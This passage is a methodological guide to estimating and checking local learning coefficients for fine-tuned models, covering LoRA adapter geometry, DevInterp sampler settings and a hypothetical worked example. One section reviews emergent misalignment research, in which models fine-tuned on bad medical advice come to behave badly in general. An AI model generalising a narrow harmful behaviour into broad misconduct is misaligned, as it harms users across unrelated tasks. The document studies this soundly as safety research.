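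A guarantee about fine-tuned performance would require Bayesian fine-tuning. An earlier version of Munn and Wei's *Leveraging Free Energy in Pretraining Model Selection for Improved Fine-tuning* calculates the expected test error for two ways of using the downstream posterior. Averaging the predictions of all its weights gives an error of K₁(w₁) + λ₁/n₁ to leading order, and choosing a checkpoint with low free energy reduces a closely related quantity. Drawing a single setting of the weights gives an error of K₁(w₁) + (λ₁ + ν)/n₁, where ν is the singular fluctuation, another positive number that depends on the model and the data. Munn and Wei concede that their strategy does not appear to control this second error. A fine-tuned model is a single setting of the weights, and after 100 steps it may not be a typical draw from the posterior.

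### The learning coefficient of a LoRA adapter

*Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Ferry, Monod and Yano, 2026) examines what λ a LoRA adapter should have in theory. An adapter with inner dimension r can produce any update BA whose rank (its number of independent rows) is at most r. The updates of one exact rank form a smooth surface, or stratum. Where strata of different ranks meet, the loss can have singularities like the one at the centre of the cross in u²v².

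Suppose the best update has rank ρ. If ρ equals r, all columns of B and all rows of A are in use, and the only free directions come from multiplying B by an invertible matrix and A by its inverse. If ρ is smaller than r, some columns and rows are left over. A spare column of B and its matching row of A change the model only when both are nonzero, just as u²v² rises above zero only when u and v are both nonzero.

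For one adapted matrix with p rows and q columns, this geometry gives

λ = ½·min over s of [(p+q)ρ − ρ² + s(p−ρ) + (q−ρ−s)(r−ρ−s)],

where s is a whole number from 0 to r − ρ and r is no larger than q. Miki Aoyagi and Sumio Watanabe derived the formula in 2005 for reduced-rank regression, a linear model whose coefficient matrix has limited rank. For the smallest adapter, with p = q = r = 1 and ρ = 0, it gives λ = 1/2, as for the cross. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 16, which has 131,072 weights, it gives these values:

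| Rank of the best update | λ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32,736 |
| 1 | 34,780 |
| 8 | 49,080 |
| 16 | 65,408 |

A regular model with as many weights would have λ = 65,536. At full rank, the symmetry between A and B lowers λ by only 128, which is 1/2 for each of its 256 free directions, but surplus rank can halve λ.

This formula uses the rank of the best update, which a short run does not reveal. Batch noise pushes every column of B in some direction, so gradient steps generally give the update rank 16 almost immediately, even if the best update has rank 1. Using the saved adapter's rank would therefore give 65,408 when the correct value might be 34,780.

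LoRA's usual starting point shows that the LLC depends on the exact position even where the loss has no slope. Suppose the best update is zero, so that the run starts at a minimum. There B is zero and A is random with full rank, so every weight in B changes the model and none in A does. The LLC is half the number of weights in B, or 32,768. At A = B = 0 the model is the same, but the LLC is 32,736. Ferry and colleagues prove more generally that rescaling any optimal pair A and B, without changing their product, can bring them arbitrarily close to a pair whose learning coefficient is no larger.

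The formula also assumes that the data can distinguish all the updates the adapter can make. To find out which ones it can, Ferry and colleagues linearize the network around the pretrained weights. For each input x, they multiply the activations entering the adapted layer by the sensitivity of the output to changes in that layer, which gives a matrix Φ(x). An update BA changes the output by approximately the sum of the products of matching entries in Φ(x) and BA. The covariance of Φ over all inputs then determines the loss, and an update that has zero weight under this covariance leaves every prediction unchanged.

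Invisible updates lower λ only if the adapter can produce them. If every invisible matrix has rank above r + ρ, the difference between two possible adapters is never invisible and the formula still holds. Otherwise, λ is half the number of directions that change the predictions to first order, plus the coefficient of a smaller singular model for the remaining directions. Very different adapters can then be equally good. In a 3 by 3 example with r = 2, the true update has rank 1 and λ = 3 with multiplicity 2. A rank-2 update gives the same predictions and also has λ = 3, but with multiplicity 3. The rank-2 update therefore dominates the posterior in the limit, though at 6,000 examples its advantage from the log log n term is only 2.2 nats.

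### What the LoRA experiments estimate

Ferry and colleagues estimate λ from how the average loss changes with temperature. At a minimum and for large n, the average of nL_n rises by about λ for every unit increase in 1/β. They sample the posterior at several values of β around 1/log n, fit a curve with a quadratic term to the averages, and take its slope at 1/β = log n. They include the quadratic term because the relation isn't linear at finite n. Like Watanabe's two-temperature estimator, theirs doesn't need the checkpoint's loss as a reference.

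Away from a minimum, the curve's slope estimates the same quantity as the variance-based estimator, so a loss with a nonzero gradient can again produce a plausible positive coefficient. Using several temperatures therefore doesn't correct for a checkpoint that isn't at a minimum.

In the first experiment, the data came from an exactly linear model built from the features of a small frozen ReLU network. When the adapter's rank equalled that of the true update, the estimates of λ agreed with a prediction based on curvature alone. They fell below Aoyagi and Watanabe's value, and the gap grew in deeper layers. When the adapter had rank 8 and the true update had rank 1, the estimates were far above the curvature prediction but still below Aoyagi and Watanabe's value. This supports the claim that surplus rank contributes to λ in a way that the curvature prediction leaves out. The true model was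 known, but the covariance was degenerate, so there was no exact λ to compare with the estimates. The experiment therefore tests the predicted pattern more than the accuracy of each estimate.

The second experiment used actual fine-tuning on a small scale. Ferry and colleagues pretrained a ReLU network and a two-block transformer on upright handwritten digits, then trained one rank-8 adapter at a time on 500 digits rotated by 25 degrees. For a 24 by 24 layer of the ReLU network, the reduced-rank formula gives λ = 160 for an update of the full rank 8. All the estimates of λ were far below their theoretical values. Most agreed with the curvature prediction; the exceptions were in the first layer of the ReLU network and the first block of the transformer. So in most of the adapted layers, the estimate gave little information beyond a count of sufficiently steep directions.

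Ferry and colleagues also checked the linear approximation during this training. Its error was small compared with the change in the output early on, but grew until it was about as large as the change itself. Some layers stayed close to linear for longer. This is a problem for short runs because the approximation is most accurate near the pretrained weights, where an adapter has usually not reached a minimum, and it can fail by the time the adapter reaches one. They therefore present the theory as a description of the geometry around the pretrained model and advise against using it to approximate a whole fine-tuning run.

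Their third experiment used 512 sentence pairs with human similarity ratings to fit rank-8 adapters to RoBERTa, a pretrained 12-layer language model, adapting one attention matrix at a time. The reduced-rank formula gives a learning coefficient of 6,112 for each matrix, but every estimate was below 256. The estimates were lower mainly because the model produced only one number per sentence pair, so 512 pairs can constrain at most 512 directions to first order, and each direction adds ½ to the coefficient. This limit would not apply to the constructed run, because its 6,000 answers contain about 1.8 million tokens, each with a whole distribution to predict.

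For this test, Ferry and colleagues replaced RoBERTa with its linear approximation before fitting the adapter. The estimates therefore describe a linear model built from RoBERTa's features, and the fitted adapter may behave differently in the original network. The estimates still show that λ varies strongly between layers for adapters of the same size, so a difference in LLC between adapters in different layers can't be attributed to the training data alone.

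On convergence, the theory mainly assumes that some adapter reproduces the data distribution exactly and that λ describes the loss around such adapters. It does not specify how many training steps are needed to reach one. The experiments estimate λ at the fitted adapter and do not track it through the first few hundred steps of a language model's fine-tuning.

### Broad and narrow misalignment

Research on emergent misalignment offers indirect evidence about which solutions fine-tuning tends to find. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine or to behave badly in general. If both solutions fit the data about equally well and fine-tuning tends to find the general one, SLT would explain this by the general solution having a lower λ.

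*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) found that models can learn the narrow solution if training penalizes them for changing their answers on other topics. Without the penalty, they learned the general solution. The paper describes the general solution as more efficient, because it reached a lower loss, and more stable, because perturbations harmed it less.

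The lower loss supports a preference for the general solution, but this preference doesn't involve λ, because a posterior favours a better fit through the term n·L_n. With a narrow prior, the posterior can also favour whichever of two equally good fits is closer to the pretrained weights, even if both have the same λ.

Stability is closer to degeneracy in the SLT sense, but it is still a different quantity. Random noise of standard deviation τ in every weight raises a quadratic loss by ½τ² times the sum of its curvatures. The losses u² and 100u² both have λ = 1/2, but the same noise raises the second 100 times as much. A posterior with a broad prior would favour the flatter minimum by ½·log 100 ≈ 2.3 nats. This advantage is in the remainder term of the free energy formula, which does not grow with n.

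Measuring the LLC of both solutions would not by itself establish which is simpler. The penalty helps hold the narrow model in place, so the fine-tuning loss without the penalty probably still slopes there. That slope would lower the narrow model's LLC estimate, so the narrow solution could appear simpler than the general one even if its complexity term were larger.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a better-aligned run with a similar or lower loss and didn't find one. This is consistent with Soligo and colleagues' result, in which the narrow solution had a higher loss. If no competing solution fits the data equally well, λ can't act as a tiebreaker, and the better fit may be enough to explain the outcome. If such a solution exists but is too far from the pretrained weights for a short run to reach, the starting point explains why nobody found it.

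## How to check an LLC claim about a fine-tuned model

An LLC estimate for a checkpoint from unfinished training depends on the slope of the loss and the sampler settings as well as on the model's complexity. The seven steps below separate these influences as far as possible.

The running example is hypothetical. A researcher fine-tunes all the weights of one pretrained model on 6,000 question-answer pairs for 375 steps, once with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ (the "slow" model) and once with 10⁻⁴ (the "fast" model). All measurements use another 6,000 pairs from the same source. Losses are in nats per answer token. With b = 100 and γ = 100, the LLC estimates are 14.5 for the pretrained model, 29.5 for the slow model and 18.6 for the fast one.

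These estimates follow from the quadratic formula for slope and curvature. The pretrained and slow models lie in the same basin, which has 50 directions with curvature 100 and 40 with curvature 1. The fast model lies in a different basin, which has 20 directions with curvature 100 and 40 with curvature 1. The two minima therefore have λ = 45 and λ = 30, but the researcher doesn't know this.

### Step 1: Write down the claim

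A claim can describe the geometry around one checkpoint, compare two checkpoints, or predict what training will favour. The researcher in the example considers four claims:

- The slow model has a λ of about 29.
- Fine-tuning at the low learning rate made the model more complex, because the estimate doubled from 14.5 to 29.5.
- The higher learning rate led to a less complex model, because 18.6 is lower than 29.5.
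- With more training, the slow model will move to the fast model's solution, because that solution has a lower λ.

Writing the claim down before checking it keeps it from changing during the check. Otherwise, a measured difference in LLC between two checkpoints can easily become a claim about which solutions training tends to produce, and that claim needs different evidence.

### Step 2: Name the loss and the weights

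An LLC is defined for a particular loss and set of weights. To study what a model learned from the new answers, a researcher should use the fine-tuning data. To study how fine-tuning changed the model's fit to general text, they should use the pretraining data, but the gradient of that loss may not be zero at the fine-tuned weights, even if fine-tuning converged. If they use a mixture, the claim should state the proportions. If changing the data reverses which of two checkpoints has the higher LLC, a claim about their order holds for only one of the losses.

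A software library's default settings can select a loss different from the fine-tuning loss without warning. *DevInterp* (Snell, Wind and colleagues, 2026) documents the current version of Timaeus's Python library for LLC estimation. The library's default loss is next-token cross-entropy on sequences of equal length. The example's fine-tuning loss counts only answer tokens, so the researcher has to supply a custom loss function that returns a loss for every predicted position. Suppose this function returns zero for question tokens and padding, and the average still includes them. With 300 answer tokens among 511 positions, the loss would shrink to 59% of its proper value, which has the same effect on the estimate as lowering b from 100 to 59.

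The library can restrict sampling to layers, attention heads or embeddings. Its documentation lists no pattern for restricting sampling to LoRA adapters, so a researcher who studies an adapter should check which weights the sampler changes.

The reference loss, which the estimator subtracts, also needs care. In version 1 of the library, it defaults to the model's average loss over one batch per chain, according to Timaeus' *devinterp.slt package*. With four chains and batches of 16, that is 64 pairs. If the loss has a standard deviation of 0.3 across pairs, the reference loss has a standard error of 0.0375. The estimator multiplies this by b = 100, which adds a standard error of 3.75 to the estimate. The researcher can avoid most of this error by using the checkpoint's average loss on all 6,000 measurement pairs as the reference.

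### Step 3: Measure how unfinished the run is

The researcher computes the gradient at each checkpoint, then continues training from there to see how much further the loss falls. A flat training curve can't replace these measurements, because a falling learning rate also flattens the curve.

The gradient should be averaged over the whole measurement set. Noise from a small batch increases the gradient's squared length, so Cai accumulates the gradient over the full training set. If the gradients of single pairs had a total variance of 3,000, a batch of 64 would add about 47 to the squared length, which is only 10 for the slow model.

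The extra training should use the measurement pairs, because the sampler will use them too. It should restart at a nonzero learning rate low enough that batch noise does not keep the loss far above its minimum, and continue until the loss stops falling. Some of the drop in loss will come from fitting the noise in these particular pairs. The calculation should include that part, since the sampler can also lower the loss by fitting the same noise.

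| | Pretrained | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 6.3 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Loss gained by further training | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Squared gradient length after further training | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

If the loss levels off and then starts falling again, the first plateau was probably a saddle. The limit in the next step does not hold near a saddle, because it assumes that the loss does not curve downwards in any direction.

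### Step 4: Convert the gain into units of the estimate

Multiplying the gain by b gives 20 for the pretrained model, 5 for the slow one and 1 for the fast one. These are approximately the amounts by which the slope lowers the three estimates. The gain misses flat directions in which further training makes little progress, but the remaining gradient g′ gives a limit for those. Together, the slope term is at most

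b · (loss gained) + b²‖g′‖²/γ.

This follows from the quadratic formula. In each direction, the slope term is at most b times the remaining loss gap and at most b²g²/γ. If further training leaves a fraction f of the distance to the minimum, it closes a fraction 1 − f² of the loss gap and leaves a fraction f² of the squared gradient. In every direction, the sum above is therefore a weighted average of the two bounds, so it can't be smaller than the lower one. The derivation assumes that further training doesn't move the weights away from the minimum in any direction.

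The original gradient alone would give a much weaker limit. For the slow model, b²‖g‖²/γ is about 1,000, which is 34 times the estimate, because nearly all of the gradient lies in steep directions.

Adding the limit to the estimate gives the highest possible complexity term:

| | Pretrained | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 14.5 | 29.5 | 18.6 |
| Limit on the slope term | 20.8 | 5.8 | 1.8 |
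| Possible complexity term | 14.5 to 35.3 | 29.5 to 35.3 | 18.6 to 20.4 |

The ranges for the pretrained and slow models overlap, so the doubled estimate is not evidence that fine-tuning increased complexity. The ranges for the slow and fast models do not overlap. The slow model's larger slope term makes the difference between these two models look smaller than it is.

### Step 5: Vary the sampler settings and read the traces

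Varying γ alone does not reveal the slope. At b = 100, raising γ from 10 to 1,000 lowers the slow model's estimate from 37.8 to 19.5 and the pretrained model's from 22.8 to 4.6, but the difference between them stays at about 15. Similarly, in Cai's handwritten-digit networks, the late rise in the estimate that uses the checkpoint's loss as reference appeared in all 20 combinations of network and localization width, even though the rise depends on that choice of reference.

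The γ sweep does settle the descriptive claim. The estimate ranges from 19.5 to 37.8 across the sweep, while λ is 45, so it is not a measurement of λ. The researcher could still report it as an approximate count of constrained directions at a stated γ/b.

To detect the slope, the researcher should change b and γ in proportion. In the quadratic model, this changes only the slope term. The estimates then lie on a straight line when plotted against b, and extending the line to b = 0 gives the complexity term.

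| b and γ | Pretrained | Slow | Fast | Slow minus pretrained | Slow minus fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.5 | 29.5 | 18.6 | 15.0 | 10.9 |
| 300 | −26.1 | 18.9 | 16.0 | 45.0 | 2.9 |
| 690 | −105.3 | −1.8 | 10.9 | 103.5 | −12.7 |
| Extended to 0 | 34.8 | 34.8 | 19.9 | 0 | 14.9 |

The difference between the slow and pretrained models is proportional to b, as it would be if the slope caused the entire difference. The difference between the slow and fast models shrinks as b grows, and at b = 690, the default for 6,000 examples, their order is reversed. A researcher who used only the default would have concluded that the higher learning rate made the model more complex.

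The straight line depends on the quadratic approximation, so b can't be set too low. The estimate divided by b is the average rise in loss along the chain. For the slow model this is 0.29 nats per token at b = 100, but the formula gives 3.4 at b = 10, which is too large a rise for the sampled models to still be nearly optimal.

Step size and chain length need separate checks. In a direction with curvature a, SGLD with step size ε inflates the sample variance by a factor of 1/(1 − ε(ba + γ)/4). To keep this error to 1% in the slow model's steep directions, ε must be 4·10⁻⁶. At that step size, the variance in the directions with curvature 1 takes about 3,750 steps to reach 95% of its final value. After 200 steps, it has reached only 15% of that value, and the LLC estimate is about 21 instead of 29.5.

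The example call in *DevInterp* uses four chains, 200 draws and b = 30. Users can also set the number of steps between draws and the number of burn-in steps to discard. For this model, both would have to be much larger than in a quick test. The documentation warns that all sampling is sensitive to such settings.

Cai shows on the loss u²v² that steps that are too small or too large can both give misleading estimates. The chains started at (0.2, 0.2), away from the minima, and an exact sampler would have given about 0.43. Steps 500 times smaller than the chosen size gave a mean-based estimate of 3.3, because the chains had not had time to descend from their starting point. Steps ten times larger than the chosen size gave a mean-based estimate of 0.52, which looked plausible, but the variance-based estimate averaged 3.1 and varied widely between trials.

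The loss traces show three kinds of failure:

- **Drift:** the loss still has a trend at the end of the chain. The researcher can check for this by recomputing the estimate from different later portions of the chain.
- **Escape:** the loss drops to a new level and stays there. Further training lowered the slow model's loss by 0.05, so a chain that settles more than 0.05 below the checkpoint's loss has probably found a different basin.
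- **Divergence:** the loss spikes or becomes undefined. An estimate above d/2, half the number of weights, also points to divergence, because no λ can be that large.

The current version of the library returns an estimate and a trace for every chain, so disagreement between chains is easy to see. Timaeus' *devinterp package* describes a tool that version 1 also offered for varying step size and temperature together. Its diagnostics included the sizes of the gradient and the noise, and how often a sampler that corrects its own step-size errors would accept a step. A low acceptance rate means the steps are too large.

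A researcher who only wants to compare models may not need perfectly calibrated estimates. In Hitchcock and Hoogland's larger deep linear networks, the RMSProp and Adam variants of SGLD ranked networks correctly at step sizes too small to give accurate values. This result comes from exact minima, so step 4 is still necessary. The sweeps can be quick on small models. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested four step sizes, from 10⁻⁴ to 3·10⁻³, on one attention head of a small transformer, and each curve over the whole of training took about 15 minutes on one Google TPU chip.

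### Step 6: Compare the mean and the variance of the loss

A slope lowers the mean-based estimate and raises the variance-based one. Without a slope, a direction that curves upwards never contributes more to the variance-based estimate than to the mean-based one. If the variance-based estimate is clearly higher, the likely causes are a slope, batch noise or steps that are too large.

| | Pretrained | Slow | Fast |
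|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-based estimate | 14.5 | 29.5 | 18.6 |
| Variance-based estimate, without batch noise | 29.6 | 29.6 | 14.9 |

For the pretrained model, the second estimate is twice the first, so the slope must be large. The supposed effect of fine-tuning disappears in the variance-based estimates, but the difference between the slow and fast models grows from 10.9 to 14.7.

This comparison requires a correction for batch noise. If the loss has a standard deviation of 0.3 across pairs, evaluating it on batches of 64 adds about 14 to every variance-based estimate at b = 100. The fast model's 14.9 would become 29. A researcher can evaluate the loss on all the measurement pairs at each sampled weight, or apply Cai's correction with enough repeated evaluations. On the loss u²v², the corrected estimate averaged 1.8 with two evaluations per sampled weight, and between 0.37 and 0.52 with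 16 or more. Replacing negative results with zero caused part of the excess in the two-evaluation estimate.

Estimating the variance also takes more samples than estimating the mean. With 200 independent draws from the slow model, the standard error is about 0.4 for the mean-based estimate and about 3 for the variance-based estimate. Successive steps of a chain are not independent, so 200 draws from a chain usually give larger standard errors.

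### Step 7: Run the controls

**The pretrained model on the same loss.** A researcher needs this measurement to show that fine-tuning changed the LLC. The slope distorts this measurement the most because the pretrained model has never trained on the new loss, so the comparison is only useful together with steps 3 to 6.

The researcher can also estimate the LLCs of the runs that step 3 continued to convergence. At b = 100, the estimate is 34.5 for the continued slow run and 19.6 for the continued fast run. It is also 34.5 for the run continued from the pretrained model at the low rate. The slow model still has the higher LLC when each model is at its own minimum, which supports the comparison between them. But the result counts against the prediction, because the slow run converged without moving to the fast model's solution, even though that solution has a lower λ.

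A continued run can also leave the basin near the original checkpoint. If its behaviour on test questions changes sharply, or its loss falls again after a long plateau, its LLC may describe a solution the short run was not approaching.

**Repeated seeds.** Several chains from one checkpoint measure only the sampler's noise. To measure how much training outcomes vary, the researcher has to repeat the fine-tuning with the data in a different order. Cai averaged five chains within each network, then calculated the spread across five networks. Suppose five slow runs average 29.3 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and five fast runs average 18.7 with a standard deviation of 1.8. The difference is 10.6 with a standard error of about 1.05, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

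**Fine-tuning on shuffled labels.** The researcher randomly shuffles the answers among the questions and repeats both runs with the same settings. These models can still learn the style and vocabulary of the answers, but not which answer belongs to which question. All estimates should use the unshuffled measurement pairs, so that the loss function stays the same.

Suppose the shuffled slow run has an estimate of 26.5. That is 12 above the pretrained model's 14.5, compared with a rise of 15 in the real run. Most of the rise therefore does not require learning the correct answers, and the claim that fine-tuning made the model more complex loses its remaining support. If the shuffled fast run has an estimate of 25.1, the two shuffled runs differ by only 1.4, which is within the spread between seeds, so the effect of the learning rate appears only when the data contain a relation between questions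 and answers. If the shuffled runs had also differed by 11, the higher learning rate would still have led to a less complex model, but the researcher could not have attributed this to how the model learned the task.

### Verdicts by type of claim

No single result in the table is enough to support a claim. The "possible range" is the one from step 4, which runs from the estimate to the estimate plus the limit on the slope term.

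| Claim | Results that support it | Results that weaken it | Results that leave it undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| A checkpoint has a certain λ | The limit on the slope term is small compared with the estimate, and the estimate barely changes with γ, b, step size and chain length | The estimate is negative or above d/2, or it changes steadily with γ/b | Further training still lowers the loss, or the chains disagree |
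| One fine-tuned model is more complex than another | Their possible ranges do not overlap, the variance-based estimates and the continued runs give the same order, and the difference exceeds the spread between seeds | The difference is proportional to b when γ/b is fixed, or it disappears in the continued runs | The ranges overlap, there is only one run per setting, or the estimates use different losses or sets of weights |
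| Fine-tuning made a model more or less complex | The pretrained and fine-tuned ranges do not overlap, and shuffled labels do not produce the same change | The variance-based estimates show no change, or shuffled labels produce most of it | The pretrained model's slope term could be as large as the change |
| Training will favour the solution with the lower λ | Repeated runs end at that solution, and neither a lower loss nor a shorter distance from the pretrained weights explains it | Continued or repeated runs converge to another solution | LLC estimates alone, however accurate |
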